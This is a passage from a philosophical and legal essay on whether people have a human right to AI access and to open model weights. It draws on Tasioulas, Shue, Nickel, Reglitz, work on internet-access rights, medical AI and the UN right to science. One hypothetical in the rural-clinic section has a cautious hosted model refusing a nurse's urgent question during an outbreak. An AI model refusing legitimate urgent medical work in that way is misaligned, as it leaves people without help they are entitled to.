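In *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties*, Elizabeth Ashford answers O'Neill's objection about missing duty-bearers by pointing out that negative rights can have the same problem. When harm comes from the combined behaviour of very many people, nobody can say which of them wronged a particular victim, and institutions have to allocate the duties in these cases too. Ashford concludes that positive and negative rights are both genuine before the institutions exist, and that they give people reason to build those institutions. If that is correct, the lack of an agency responsible for AI access doesn't prove that the right doesn't exist.

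A more precise version of O'Neill's objection poses a stronger challenge to a right to AI access. Adam Etinson argues in *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* that whether people can claim a right depends on more than whether they can name who has the duty, so the objection applies most naturally to abstract rights, not welfare rights. "AI access" is very abstract. A villager who knew which ministry to approach would still not know whether to ask for a phone, a subscription, a tutor in her own language or a file of model weights.

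Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two ways to assign the duty. On an institutional view of human rights, it falls on a person's own state. If the state can't or won't act, the duty spreads to others, such as richer countries, until it reaches whoever is best able to help, which could be an AI company. On an interactional view, everyone has the duties directly, but positive duties are "imperfect", meaning that they are serious but those who have them may choose how to fulfil them.

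On either view, a company could owe something to people who lack AI, but it is much harder to show that it owes them model weights. A company with discretion about how to help could offer a free hosted service, pay for connections or train teachers, and someone who preferred to download the model could not insist on it. On the institutional view, companies also have a duty only after governments have failed, and only because people's needs are unmet. A cheaper and safer form of help will usually meet those needs.

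O'Neill's objection does not apply to a right not to be stopped, because when the state bans a download, everyone knows who is stopping the user. A user who wants to defend open weights therefore has a stronger case for objecting to a ban than for demanding a release, at least by this test.

### Whether it would concern other countries

Some philosophers start from what human rights do in politics. In Raz's later work, they are standards that a state must meet to keep its protection against outside interference. Charles Beitz treats them as matters of international concern, so when a government fails to secure them, other countries may criticise it or have to help it. Reglitz illustrates the idea with medical care. A country's cuts to its health service are a domestic matter if decent basic care remains, but denying some of its people basic care is a matter of international concern.

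By this standard, a government that blocked all AI services to keep its citizens ignorant would deserve foreign criticism, though the familiar right to information would explain most of what was wrong. A government that banned the download of one model with dangerous biological abilities, but left ordinary AI available, would be much more like the country that trimmed its health service. Other governments might well welcome the ban, because a pandemic can cross borders and they would have more reason to complain if the model were released.

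The political accounts are controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an asteroid that leaves New Zealand as the only state on Earth. New Zealanders would still have human rights, although no other country could be concerned with them. Anyone convinced by this can treat international concern as typical of human rights but not as part of what makes them rights. Whether AI access is a human right would then depend on the importance of people's interest in it and the burden of the corresponding duty.

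### Too many rights

People often call things human rights because doing so draws attention to them. Reglitz lists land, friendship, a happy life and sexual pleasure among the human rights that writers have proposed. The usual worry is "rights inflation," in which human rights lose their force as more things are called rights. To prevent this, the philosopher Maurice Cranston wanted to reserve the term "human right" for extremely important goods. Others add that a new right should address a common and serious threat, impose no larger burden than necessary and be feasible in most countries.

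In 1968 Richard Bilder observed that the UN General Assembly in effect decided which claims counted as international human rights. Philip Alston quoted him in *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984), warned that the Assembly's authority was in serious danger, and proposed quality control for new rights. Two years later the Assembly adopted criteria in Resolution 41/120. According to Jimoh's summary in *The Status of “New Rights” Before the African Human Rights Commission* (2024), a new right should be consistent with existing human rights, fundamental, precise, realistic to implement and widely supported. Jimoh counts more than fifty proposed rights still awaiting recognition. From 2010 to 2022 the Assembly recognised two rights, the right to water and sanitation and the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment.

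A general right to AI access would be hard to define precisely, because its supporters want such different things. It also has little support. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, includes access among the issues such a bill raises, but notes that many people who work on human rights dislike creating new rights, partly because they fear rights inflation. Shany recommends informal standards for now.

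A right to model weights has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is precise, because the files are either published or not, and publishing them costs a developer very little. But the right is hard to call fundamental when most people would never run the files, and for a dangerous model it would conflict with the right to life, one of the best-established human rights.

Rights inflation is a reason to be careful about recognizing new rights, but it doesn't prove that a particular right doesn't exist. If AI access did pass both of Tasioulas's thresholds, it would be a right no matter how many others also passed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions a compromise for very demanding rights, which is to turn them partly into goals. Governments would commit to some immediate steps and to steady progress on the rest. This seems well suited to AI access in poor countries, where a government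 could put AI services in public libraries this year and promise wider access as internet connections improve.

### When access endangers other people

Danger first matters at the burden threshold. The burden of a duty is ordinarily money or effort, and by that measure a basic AI service for everyone looks achievable. Unlimited use of the best model for everyone does not, given the shortages of power and computing that Crowcroft and colleagues expect. Tasioulas similarly rejects a right to live in luxury because there isn't enough to go round. Open weights are nearly free to copy, but they may burden other people's safety.

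Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a case that shows how the argument works when safety isn't a problem. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Lives were at stake, and sharing the design would have cost the family some income, so if the interest theory supports a right to any technology, it supports a right to the forceps.

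Suppose the same design had also shown any reader how to poison the city's water. The mothers' interest would be just as strong, but a duty to publish the design would endanger everyone in London. This suggests that the Chamberlens should have attended every birth they could and trained other surgeons under supervision, but that nobody had a right to the printed design.

Tasioulas's account leads to the same result for a model with a dangerous capability. Tasioulas says that the burdens that can defeat a right include excessive sacrifices in our ability to fulfil other human rights, such as the right to life. If publishing a model's weights would seriously endanger many lives, a duty to publish them fails the threshold, so there is no right to that form of access that could be outweighed. The same goes for a right against a state ban on downloading the weights. Allowing the download costs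 the state no money, but it exposes the potential victims to the same danger.

The problem is worse if access is a human right, because everyone holds a human right. Its defender can't assume that users will be vetted, as they can be when a developer releases a model selectively. If one person in ten million would use the weights to attempt mass murder, there would be 800 attempts in a world of eight billion people. How many could succeed depends on the model and on society's defences, but a universal right has to be safe even when those 800 people have access.

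Other forms of access can still pass because they expose people to much less danger. Examples are hosted use with working safeguards and open weights for a model that adds nothing to what a determined attacker could already do. The result can also change over time. If better vaccines and better screening of DNA orders made a model's biological knowledge harmless, a right to download the model could come into existence, as the right to IVF may have done.

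A defender of open weights might object that this reasoning adds up small risks to billions of people, which Tasioulas forbids. He denies that anyone has a right to take another person's organs, even if forced transplants would do more good overall, because human beings are not just places where benefits and harms occur. But we can compare the danger with the benefit for each person separately. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 80 million people, or one in every hundred. Each person then faces an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death. In return, each person gains the advantage of having the weights over using a hosted version, which for most people is close to nothing. If the chance of a pandemic were a thousand times smaller, each person's added risk would be one in ten million, and the comparison would be much closer. The conclusion therefore depends on the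 size of the risk, and a mere possibility of misuse is not enough to support it.

### Whether this hides a trade-off in a definition

This way of limiting a right seems suspicious. Users' interest in having the weights conflicts with potential victims' interest in staying alive, and someone has to choose between them. If users have a right that the danger outweighs, a government that restricts them still owes them something, just as Thomson's starving man owes something to the owner of the pie he ate. Saying that users never had the right lets the government impose the same restriction without owing them anything. A censor could use the same method to claim that banning dangerous speech leaves freedom of speech intact, since the right never covered such speech.

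One of Tasioulas's own examples seems to support the objection. In it, people are so hostile to gay teachers that they would bring down the whole education system to keep them out. Tasioulas says that their hostility has no bearing on whether gay people have a right to equal treatment. It might force a government to give way for a time, but the government would then be infringing an existing right and would owe an apology and reparation. An advocate of open weights can argue that would-be mass murderers are also in the wrong, so their wickedness should not cancel an innocent person's right to download a model.

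The cases differ in how the harm comes about. The people who hate gay teachers object to carrying out a duty, and under Tasioulas's rule, the burdens of a duty don't count when they come from the mistaken moral beliefs of those who would have to fulfil it. A murderer who downloads a model doesn't object to the duty. He is one of the people it serves, and he uses the model to kill others. The harm falls on victims who made no moral mistake. Few people would say that everyone has a right to a vial of smallpox and that governments infringe this right because of terrorists.

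In premise 3, Tasioulas allows only general and fairly lasting facts about human nature and social life into the definition. One such fact is that some people would use a powerful weapon if they had one. The claim that a newly released model is a powerful weapon doesn't qualify, because it is a finding about one product, which may be wrong and may be out of date within months. So the definition can exclude the category of weights that would give anyone serious help with mass killing, but it can't establish that a particular model belongs in that category. Unlike specificationism, Tasioulas's method therefore gives some guidance before anyone has settled the argument about a release.

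Raz similarly holds that when conflicting reasons defeat a right's basis on some occasions but not on all, "the general core right exists," although some of the more specific rights that people might derive from it do not. Someone could therefore accept a core right to use AI but deny that it extends to the weights of a model that could help cause a pandemic.

The objection is still right that where a government starts affects who has to prove what. A person who asserts a right has to show that the duty is safe enough, while a government that infringes an accepted right has to show that the danger is real. The censor obscures that difference by declaring a particular book dangerous and then treating the declaration as part of what free speech means. A government that relies on the burden threshold can avoid doing the same by publishing its reasons for thinking that a model belongs in the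 excluded category and letting outsiders test them.

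## Whether AI access follows from rights to health, education and other goods

Supporters of a right to AI can start from a right that almost everyone accepts, such as the right to health or to primary education, and argue that people can't adequately enjoy it without AI. They then don't have to show that AI access is important in itself. Lamentillo's linkage argument takes this form. The approach is convenient because people who disagree about why anyone has human rights can still agree that there is a right to health. Its weak point is the link between the accepted right and AI. A defender has to say which right depends on AI, how heavily, and what sort of model would be enough.

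### Shue's argument for subsistence

The American philosopher Henry Shue made the best-known linkage argument in his book *Basic Rights* (1980). He wanted to defend a right to subsistence, meaning enough food, clean water, clothing and shelter to live free from severe poverty. The philosopher Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If everyone has a right to one thing, and nobody can enjoy it without a second thing, then everyone has a right to the second thing too.
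2. People have some human rights, such as the right not to be tortured.
3. Nobody can enjoy any human right without subsistence.
4. So everyone has a right to subsistence.

For Shue, people enjoy a right only if society protects them from standard threats to it, which he defined as "common, or ordinary, and serious but remediable." Someone who could easily be assaulted, but has been lucky so far, does not yet enjoy the right against assault. He argued that hunger is a standard threat even to the right against torture, because a starving person might agree to a limited amount of torture in exchange for food.

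A critic can reply that the state could outlaw such bargains. Ashford answers that a ban would leave the starving person worse off, since they would have agreed to the torture only to avoid hunger, which was worse. Child labour is a real example. If a family depends on a child's wages, a ban may protect the child from work but leave the child hungry.

Shue calls a right basic if people need it to enjoy all other rights. AI access does not meet this test, because people without AI can still be safe from torture. A defender of a right to AI access therefore has to link it to particular rights, one at a time.

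Tomalty accepts Ashford's repair but rejects premise 1. A right not to be assaulted gives everyone a duty not to assault you, but a right to *enjoy* safety from assault would also give somebody a duty to protect you. O'Neill objects that, without institutions, this duty belongs to nobody in particular, and anyone who finds that convincing will reject the move from the first right to the second. Tomalty concludes that the linkage argument supports a legal right to subsistence, which people hold against their own state, but not a moral right that exists before any law. If so, a similar argument about AI could show at most that states should create a legal right to AI access, not that a developer who keeps its weights private is already wronging anyone.

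### Indispensable or merely useful

James Nickel turned Shue's idea into a general method, which he explains in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights* (2021). You begin with a right that your audience accepts and show that another right supports it. You then appeal to the principle of rationality that people who want an end have reason to want what it takes to achieve it. For example, if you want a working office computer, you have reason to want a screen and electricity.

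The reason to accept a supporting right is very strong, almost conclusive, if its support is indispensable. Support is indispensable if people greatly need it and nothing else practical would provide it adequately. If the support is only very useful, the reason is good, but other reasons may outweigh it. Something can be indispensable without being needed every time. Surgeons can't do without scalpels, although some operations don't need one. By the same standard, AI could be indispensable to health care even if most consultations went well without it.

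Something can be very useful without being indispensable, and the distinction matters a great deal here because AI is very useful for many things. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert once proposed that two rights count as indivisible when they are highly useful to each other. Nickel, in *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments*, rejected the proposal and kept the stricter standard of indispensability.

Nickel also warns against exaggerating the right that the argument starts from. Hardly anyone accepts a right to the best health care that any technology could provide, for which a frontier model might well be indispensable. The widely accepted right is to decent basic care, which needs less support. The same goes for education. Free meals support the right to education because hungry children do badly at school, but once every poor child eats properly, spending more on meals does nothing further for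 their schooling.

Another common mistake is to credit the supporting right with benefits that came from something else. Nickel's example is crediting a right to medical care with the large improvements in health that came from clean water and sanitation. If a village gets a nurse, a refrigerator for vaccines and an AI assistant in the same year, and fewer children die, the assistant may have contributed little to the improvement.

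### How medicines became part of a right

Medical technologies are good candidates for passing this test. Some diseases can be prevented only with a vaccine or a drug, so the right to health depends closely on that technology. A post on the Oxford University Press blog applies Shue's argument to disease, on the grounds that "there are no functioning political rights for the prematurely dead."

As with IVF, nobody could have had a right to vaccines before they were invented. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (Prince, Ong and colleagues, 2026) says that states now owe people vaccines against common diseases, because they prevent so much illness at so little cost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that when a drug is the only way to prevent heavy loss of life in an epidemic, the need for it is usually urgent enough to override its owner's exclusive control.

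In 2002 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift its restrictions on nevirapine, a drug that makes a mother with HIV less likely to pass the virus to her baby at birth. The country's medicines regulator had approved the drug, but the government had confined it to a small number of pilot sites, partly because of doubts about its safety. The court found those doubts too vague to justify withholding a drug that saved infants' lives, and it required the government to let doctors at other public hospitals and clinics prescribe nevirapine where it was medically appropriate.

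Supporters of AI access can take encouragement from this history, since a product that companies invented and patented became something that states owe people. But the right to treatment is carefully limited. Morphine, for example, is on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines, but governments control it tightly. A patient in severe pain has a strong claim to receive it from a nurse, but no claim to take home a year's supply. Hosted access to AI is like the nurse's dose, because somebody remains responsible for how people use the product.

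### The dispute over internet access

The internet is a closer precedent than medicine because, like AI, it serves many purposes. In 2011 Frank La Rue, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called it an "indispensable tool" for realising a range of human rights and urged states to make it available to everyone. Vinton Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet, disagreed in the *New York Times* in January 2012. *Vinton Cerf on Internet Access as a Human Right (Not)* (Soffer, 2012) quotes his central claim that "technology is an enabler of rights, not a right itself."

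Cerf argued, according to Communications of the ACM, that when people needed a horse to make a living, they had a right to the living rather than to the horse. He wanted to define rights by the outcomes people are trying to secure, such as free speech. CircleID's *Vint Cerf* quotes him as saying that these are "not necessarily bound to any particular technology at any particular time." On this view, a sick person has a right to care, but someone who gets it from a doctor has no further claim to an AI model.

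Mathiesen (2012), in *The Human Right to Internet Access*, replies that some rights, such as freedom of the press, derive from others. Press freedom was originally the freedom to use a machine. A government that banned books and newspapers could not credibly claim to respect free speech on the grounds that printing is just one technology for exercising it.

Mathiesen argues that free speech implies a liberty to read and publish online without censorship. Mathiesen also argues for a duty to provide connections, because communication is important to every other right. People who can't communicate can't find out what their rights are, complain when officials violate them or learn what their government is doing. Mathiesen rejects Cerf's worry that this duty would oblige governments to buy every household a computer. People would have a claim only to a reasonable baseline of access, which governments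 could provide by subsidising connections, opening computer rooms in public libraries or letting competition bring prices down.

Tomalty is more doubtful in *Is There A Human Right To Internet Access?*. Shoes help people exercise freedom of movement, but it would be odd to speak of a human right to shoes. Tomalty accepts, however, that people need more than a bare chance to exercise their freedoms. A government that let people publish only in one little-read newspaper would violate their right to free expression, and keeping them off the internet has a similar effect. Tomalty thinks this nearly justifies a legal human right to internet access, but stops short because international law is hard to update and something else may replace the internet before long.

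*The socio-economic argument for the human right to internet access* (Reglitz 2023) makes the fullest case for a separate right, adapting Nickel's method. Everyone has rights to social security, education and health care, and must have *adequate* opportunities to use them. Reglitz argues that people without the internet no longer do. Applicants for Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, must have an email address and may have to look for work online. Connecticut and Iowa accept claims for unemployment insurance only online or in person at a job centre. To Cerf's objection that the internet only enables other rights, Reglitz replies that the same is true of literacy, to which UNESCO has declared a human right.

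Reglitz distinguishes two ways a technology can justify a separate right to it. It may be practically indispensable to one accepted right, as the internet is for claiming some benefits. Or it may be systemically indispensable, meaning that people could find a substitute for any single right, but the technology supports so many rights that no substitute would serve them all as well. A free press is an example of the second kind, since citizens could in principle attend every trial and council meeting themselves. Reglitz argues for a separate right to internet access because existing rights don't fully cover what the internet does. *The Human Right to Free Internet Access* (Reglitz 2020) describes how opponents of a trade treaty between Europe and the United States gathered over three million signatures online. They could have protested without the internet, but hardly on that scale.

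### Which steps carry over to AI

Cerf's general objection to a right to technology fails for AI, as it does for printing presses, because such a right makes sense if people need the technology badly enough. But his advice is still useful. Anyone who claims a right to AI should first name the outcome and then ask whether people need AI to achieve it.

The liberty half of Mathiesen's case applies fairly well to AI. People use AI to find information and to write, so a government that blocked all AI services would interfere with much the same activities as one that censored the web. A ban on downloading one dangerous model would interfere less, because people could still use other models for these activities.

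The argument from public services applies only partly to AI. If a benefits office accepted claims only through an AI agent, people without one would be in the same position as Universal Credit applicants without email. But someone with an ordinary browser can usually fill in the form, and an office that wanted everyone to use an agent could provide one on its own website.

A larger difference is that the internet is a single network. It becomes more useful as more people join, and someone who is offline can't reach the people and offices that have moved there. But someone with last year's AI model can still write to someone with this year's, and if one model is unavailable there are usually others. So even if AI in general became indispensable, no particular model would be. Obsolescence, which Tomalty worries about, makes this problem worse, because a treaty that guaranteed access to today's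 best model would be out of date before most states had ratified it.

The systemic route is the most promising one for AI, since AI helps with health, schooling, work and legal problems at once. However, Reglitz requires a comparison with the alternatives and claims only a minimum or medium level of each supported right. A cheap general-purpose assistant might pass that test one day, but a model with dangerous biological abilities seems unlikely to add anything at that level.

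Reglitz thinks that what counts as an adequate opportunity depends partly on what others have, and that basic education must be equal because a poor education is worth even less when everyone else's is good. If rich children learn from frontier models, a less capable AI tutor may therefore be inadequate for other children. This is probably the best linkage argument for access to a strong model, but it supports a claim to equally good teaching, which a hosted tutor could provide with its advanced biology capabilities switched off. Beyond basic education, Reglitz allows families to buy better education than the state provides.

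Mathiesen's answer to misuse does not carry over to AI models. Broadcasters have used radio to incite and coordinate genocide, and governments use the internet to spy on dissidents. Mathiesen responds that people need more protection of human rights, not less internet, and that the public should expose and punish states and companies that abuse it. Mathiesen leaves aside harm by private individuals, reasoning that states and companies can ultimately regulate what happens online. That assumption is fair for the internet, but once someone has downloaded a model's weights, no company or state can regulate what they do with the model at home.

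### Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's looser link

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask what human rights imply for advanced technology in general. They first argue that human rights limit how people may use a technology, so states should restrict uses of AI that threaten those rights, such as mass surveillance by authoritarian governments. The same rights can also give people a claim to a technology when they can't secure what they are owed without it.

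The case for a right to a technology is clearest when the technology is strictly necessary to secure other rights. After an earthquake, for example, a free mobile network may be the only way to keep essential services running. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think AI may not yet meet this condition for many standard uses. A student who uses a chatbot to revise for an exam could usually revise without it.

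They then argue that necessity is too strict a test. The strength of a person's claim depends on how badly off they are, not on whether their hardship began suddenly, so a child who never gets decent schooling may have as urgent a claim as an earthquake victim. A technology can also be the best feasible way to help even when it isn't the only way. By "feasible" they mean achievable with the money, institutions and politics that people have. A country could in theory train thousands of new teachers, but reforms can take decades, and foreign aid often comes with conditions that distort how governments spend it. A technology that reaches people directly can avoid some of these obstacles.

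The looser test would let AI qualify much sooner. It also seems right about cases that people care about, since a parent whose daughter is ten can't wait twenty years for a reform. But the test makes the conclusion less stable, because the best feasible option changes whenever a better one appears. It also requires comparing ways of providing AI. If a hosted tutor would teach the girl just as well as published weights and endanger fewer strangers, then publishing the weights is not the best feasible way to teach her.

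Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see three difficulties for their argument, one of which is that it may cover only some technologies. They accept this, and reply that the argument works best for technologies that affect most areas of life, as electricity does and AI may.

Another objection is that human rights traditionally bind states, not inventors. One reply is that both the institutional and the interactional view of human rights can place duties on an AI company. On the interactional view, a developer should do its fair share of helping, and sometimes more when others plainly aren't doing theirs. It therefore can't treat people who are sick or unschooled as solely the government's responsibility.

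The last difficulty is that such claims end once people's basic needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore describe the support that human rights provide as strong but conditional. For a model release, this limit means that a developer can count only the gains to people whose basic needs are unmet, and not those to the much larger number of people for whom the model would be a convenience.

### Medical AI under the right to health

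Prince and colleagues apply the argument in detail to the right to health. They identify three duties this right places on states that AI could help fulfil: providing good-quality care, giving everyone fair access to it, and providing new kinds of care that only AI makes possible. For the first two, they mainly have in mind "efficient AI," which does existing work faster or better, such as reading scans or sorting emergency patients. "Novel AI" does what people can't do unaided, such as tailoring treatment to a patient's genes and medical history.

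Their evidence for better care includes a test in which an AI system outperformed radiologists at finding breast cancer. Depending on the data set, it reduced false alarms by 1.2 to 5.7% and missed cancers by 2.7 to 9.4%, even though the radiologists could also see each patient's history and earlier scans. In another comparison, language models correctly answered 80% of specialised medical queries and 88.8% of general wellness questions, while fourth-year medical students correctly answered 92.6% of the wellness questions. One of those models was GPT-4, which is several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

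However, greater accuracy doesn't necessarily improve health. AI that reads scans can find more cancers without saving lives if patients can't get treatment. The time savings that Prince and colleagues report are also small per use. AI software that writes up consultations saved doctors about 15,700 hours in a year, but over more than 2.5 million uses, or less than 25 seconds each. One case study does report health gains, for a person with dementia whose home had automatic monitoring and who regained continence and wandered half as much at night. But it covers only that person, so it can't show what a national programme would achieve.

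To support a right to a frontier model, a trial would have to compare it with an ordinary model and count how many patients recovered or pupils could read, rather than correct answers on a test. If a thousand clinics with AI had fewer deaths than a thousand without it, that would support giving clinics AI, but it would not show whether they needed the strongest model.

The case for fair access is more persuasive because it starts from a severe shortage of health workers. In 2016 the World Health Organization expected that by 2030 the world would have 18 million fewer health workers than universal health coverage would need, and remote areas will probably never have as many specialists per person as cities. Prince and colleagues describe a system from Singapore that reads spinal scans for a painful narrowing of the spine. It saves radiologists time in a city, but in a district without radiologists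 it could be the only way to get a scan read and could identify which patients should travel to see a specialist.

They answer several objections:

- AI could make care worse or less fair, for instance through bias or by leading doctors to spend less time with patients. They reply that the duty covers only tools that actually improve care, and that existing care is biased and inaccurate too. They would accept a slight loss of quality if many more people got care as a result.
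- Poor countries have more urgent needs, such as clean water. They agree that AI should not take money from these. States must move towards the full right as their resources allow, and a tool that saves money may help them do so.
- A right to "medical AI" is too vague, while a right to one product would be absurd. They compare it to a right to pain relief, which gives nobody a right to a particular brand of paracetamol.
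- Telehealth may widen the gap between people with good internet connections and people without, and may expose patients' data. They treat these as reasons for regulation and public investment.

The first reply saves the argument by making it conditional. If AI counts only when it improves care, the duty by definition can't require harmful AI, but states still have to find out which tools improve care. The reply about brands matters most for model weights. People could have a right to medical AI as a class without having a right to any particular model, and a developer that withholds one model leaves the others available.

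Prince and colleagues conclude that states should not *unnecessarily* restrict AI innovation and may have to pay for medical AI where they can afford it. They also conclude that states should not cut foreigners off from medical AI platforms, following a UN committee's view that states should never use embargoes to restrict another country's supply of adequate medicines. On this view, a government that used export controls to keep a model from foreign hospitals would have to justify doing so.

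### What "unnecessarily" excludes

This conclusion does rule some things out, though it may seem empty because almost nobody favours unnecessary restrictions. Prince and colleagues object that the EU's AI Act counts a system's risks and gives no weight to its benefits. They think a state may not exclude medical AI because of its risks alone and must first carry out a genuine proportionality analysis. A regulator cannot show that a ban is necessary without considering how many patients would be worse off under it.

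Two possible rules show how much this requires. A health ministry might require developers to prove that diagnostic software works before hospitals rely on it. This would delay innovation, but Prince and colleagues want governments to validate medical AI, so they would presumably call the rule necessary. A legislature might ban publishing any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The ban would cover harmless medical models as well as dangerous ones. That restricts more than it needs to if evaluators can tell them apart, but if they can't, a crude limit may be the only one that works.

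Suppose that a state bans the download of one model, because tests show that it would substantially help a novice to make a pathogen, but lets hospitals use a hosted version. It is difficult to call this restriction unnecessary. Milder measures such as filters or a licence would not protect people equally well, because users can remove filters from a downloaded copy and a licence would not stop someone intent on murder. The hospitals keep the medical benefit, and researchers remain free to build new tools.

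So the word "unnecessarily" gives grounds for objecting to careless bans but very little for objecting to careful ones. Whether a ban is unnecessary depends on what the tests show and what other measures are available, and the right to health doesn't settle either question. It does require officials to count patients' losses. The harms that Prince and colleagues weigh, such as bias, breaches of privacy and poorer care, fall mostly on the patients who are also supposed to benefit. But when a patient's gain puts strangers at risk, officials need a reason to favour one over the other, which the word "unnecessarily" doesn't provide.

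### A clinic without a doctor

Suppose the only nurse at a rural clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and makes a serious mistake with 200 of them. With a modest AI model on the clinic's laptop, which can check doses, suggest diagnoses and explain treatments in the patient's language, this falls to 140. With the strongest model in the world, it would fall to 125. These numbers are invented, but a large first gain and a smaller second one are plausible for common illnesses, because the nurse's hardest problem is often a lack of tests or medicine.

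The modest model prevents 60 mistakes a month. If no other feasible option would prevent as many, the right to health gives the clinic a strong claim to the model. Since the connection fails one day in five, the clinic also has a good reason to want a model it can download. This supports open weights for the modest model, which is probably too weak to be dangerous.

The strongest model would prevent 15 more mistakes a month. The clinic could prevent 12 of these by using a hosted version while its connection works, so the other 3 depend on having the weights. Across 10,000 such clinics, that would be 30,000 mistakes a month, which is too many to ignore. But the strongest models need far more computing power than a laptop has, and if the health ministry ran the model on its own servers, the clinic would need the same unreliable connection to reach them. A better connection would therefore help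 these patients more than published weights would.

None of the 15 has to come from the dangerous capability itself. The nurse has to recognise an infection, isolate the patient and report the case, and has no use for instructions on making a virus spread faster. The ability to help the nurse and the ability to give such instructions can be hard to separate, because a model that understands viruses well may be better at both. If a strange fever broke out, a cautious hosted model might refuse a question that the nurse urgently needed to ask. The regional laboratory that investigates the outbreak could have gated access for such cases, and the nurse could call it.

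Drug discovery is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep strong biological models private. Researchers have already used AI to find and design antibiotics, and a model that is good at this may also be good at designing something harmful, because the two tasks may require nearly the same capability. But patients can benefit from a new antibiotic without running the model themselves. Their right to health gives states a reason to ensure that enough capable researchers have access to the model, including researchers in poor countries who study diseases that rich countries neglect.

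### Rights that count against the weights

Linkage arguments can also count against a proposed right. Nickel calls these negative linkage arguments. If realising a proposed right would make an accepted right impossible or much harder to realise, anyone who accepts the established right has reason to reject or narrow the proposed one. Two rights can conflict in practice without contradicting each other, as when expensive rights to education and health care compete for the same budget.

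The right to health could be used to argue both for and against a right to the weights of a dangerous biological model. Publishing the weights might speed up research into treatments, but it might also help somebody start an epidemic. When one right both supports and undermines another, Nickel says, we have to estimate which effect is greater. A supporter of open weights can reasonably demand evidence that the danger is real, because a negative linkage argument, which opposes one right on the ground that it would undermine another, needs a proven link as much as a positive one does.

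Even if an objection to the right succeeds, Nickel's milder remedy is to narrow the right rather than reject it. A right to AI for health and education could cover hosted services, gated access for medical researchers and downloads of ordinary models, but exclude the weights of any model that would substantially help someone cause an epidemic. The clinic would lose very little, and the exclusion would help protect its patients.

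## What human rights law says about access and its limits

The two main UN human rights treaties date from 1966, so neither mentions AI, but both contain rights that a developer or user could invoke against a ban on releasing a model. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone a right to benefit from science. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information. It also protects the right to life, which a government could invoke to defend the ban.

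The United States has ratified the civil and political covenant but not the economic and social one, and China has done the reverse. Neither country lets individuals complain to the UN committees that oversee these treaties, so a programmer in California or Hangzhou couldn't take a case about model weights to either committee. The covenants have more force in countries such as Canada that have ratified both. Elsewhere they are mostly a standard for judging a government's actions.

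### The right to science

Under Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits." The declaration isn't a treaty, but Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds the states that ratify it to recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" and to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, consider these articles well established in law, whereas the right to development has been more contested. The right to science is therefore a better starting point than the right to development for a legal claim to AI access.

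Governments largely ignored the right for decades. In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights set out what it thinks the right requires. A general comment is an interpretation of the treaty by a committee of independent experts. It doesn't bind states, so its influence depends on its legitimacy, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*.

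The committee counts information technology among the applications of science and names AI as an emerging technology. It uses "benefits" to mean products such as vaccines and fertilisers, scientific knowledge itself, and the way science helps people become critical citizens. A useful AI service would easily fit this description.

But states must provide access to some applications first. The committee's list of core obligations, which take priority, includes access to applications that are "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health" and other economic and social rights. This is a linkage argument in legal form. Software that reads scans in a district without radiologists might qualify, but a hobbyist's access to a frontier model would not. States must use their available resources to make other applications accessible and affordable "as far as possible."

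Two other passages give supporters of open weights more direct help. In the first, the committee wants states to promote "open science and open source publication of research." It is firmer about government-funded research, whose findings and data the public should be able to see, but companies paid for most of the leading models. In the second, the committee says that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results. That right would help a developer that wants to publish when a government wants to stop it. It does less for an employee whose company wants to keep the weights private, because the committee accepts contractual limits on publication if they are reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest.

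### Limits and precaution

Article 4 of the covenant allows a state to limit the right to science only if the limit is set out in law, promotes "the general welfare in a democratic society," and is compatible with the nature of the right. The committee infers that a limit must also leave the core obligations intact and be proportionate. If several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts rights least, and the burden on the right should not outweigh the benefit.

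The committee also endorses the precautionary principle, under which governments should try to prevent or reduce unacceptable harm that an action may cause, even if scientists aren't certain it will happen. Harm can be unacceptable because it threatens human life or health, or because it is serious and effectively irreversible. Publishing a model that could help someone start an epidemic might cause both kinds of harm.

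However, the committee applies precaution more broadly to the *use* of scientific results than to research. A state may restrict research only under Article 4, and it faces a strict burden of justification when it restricts the content of research. Model weights are hard to classify because other scientists can study them and anyone can use them. A developer would argue that a ban on publishing weights restricts research, while the government would describe it as a limit on a product.

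How much a ban on releasing a model restricts research may depend on the ban's scope. If the state lets the developer publish its methods, test results and a description of the model, science can continue much as before, and the ban mainly restricts access to a working tool. If the state also suppresses the paper, it is restricting the content of research and needs a much stronger reason. Researchers who study how models work internally are an intermediate case because they need the weights. Gated access would reduce the restriction on their research but wouldn't remove it, since the government or developer would decide who counts as a researcher.

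The committee adds that precaution should not prevent scientific progress, and that in disputed cases the public should learn about the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. Its advice on AI is brief, and it concedes that there are "no easy solutions." It says states should spread the benefits of new technologies while reducing the risks, require large technology companies to check their effects on human rights, and make international agreements about dangerous technologies.

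### Public participation and Canada's AI strategy

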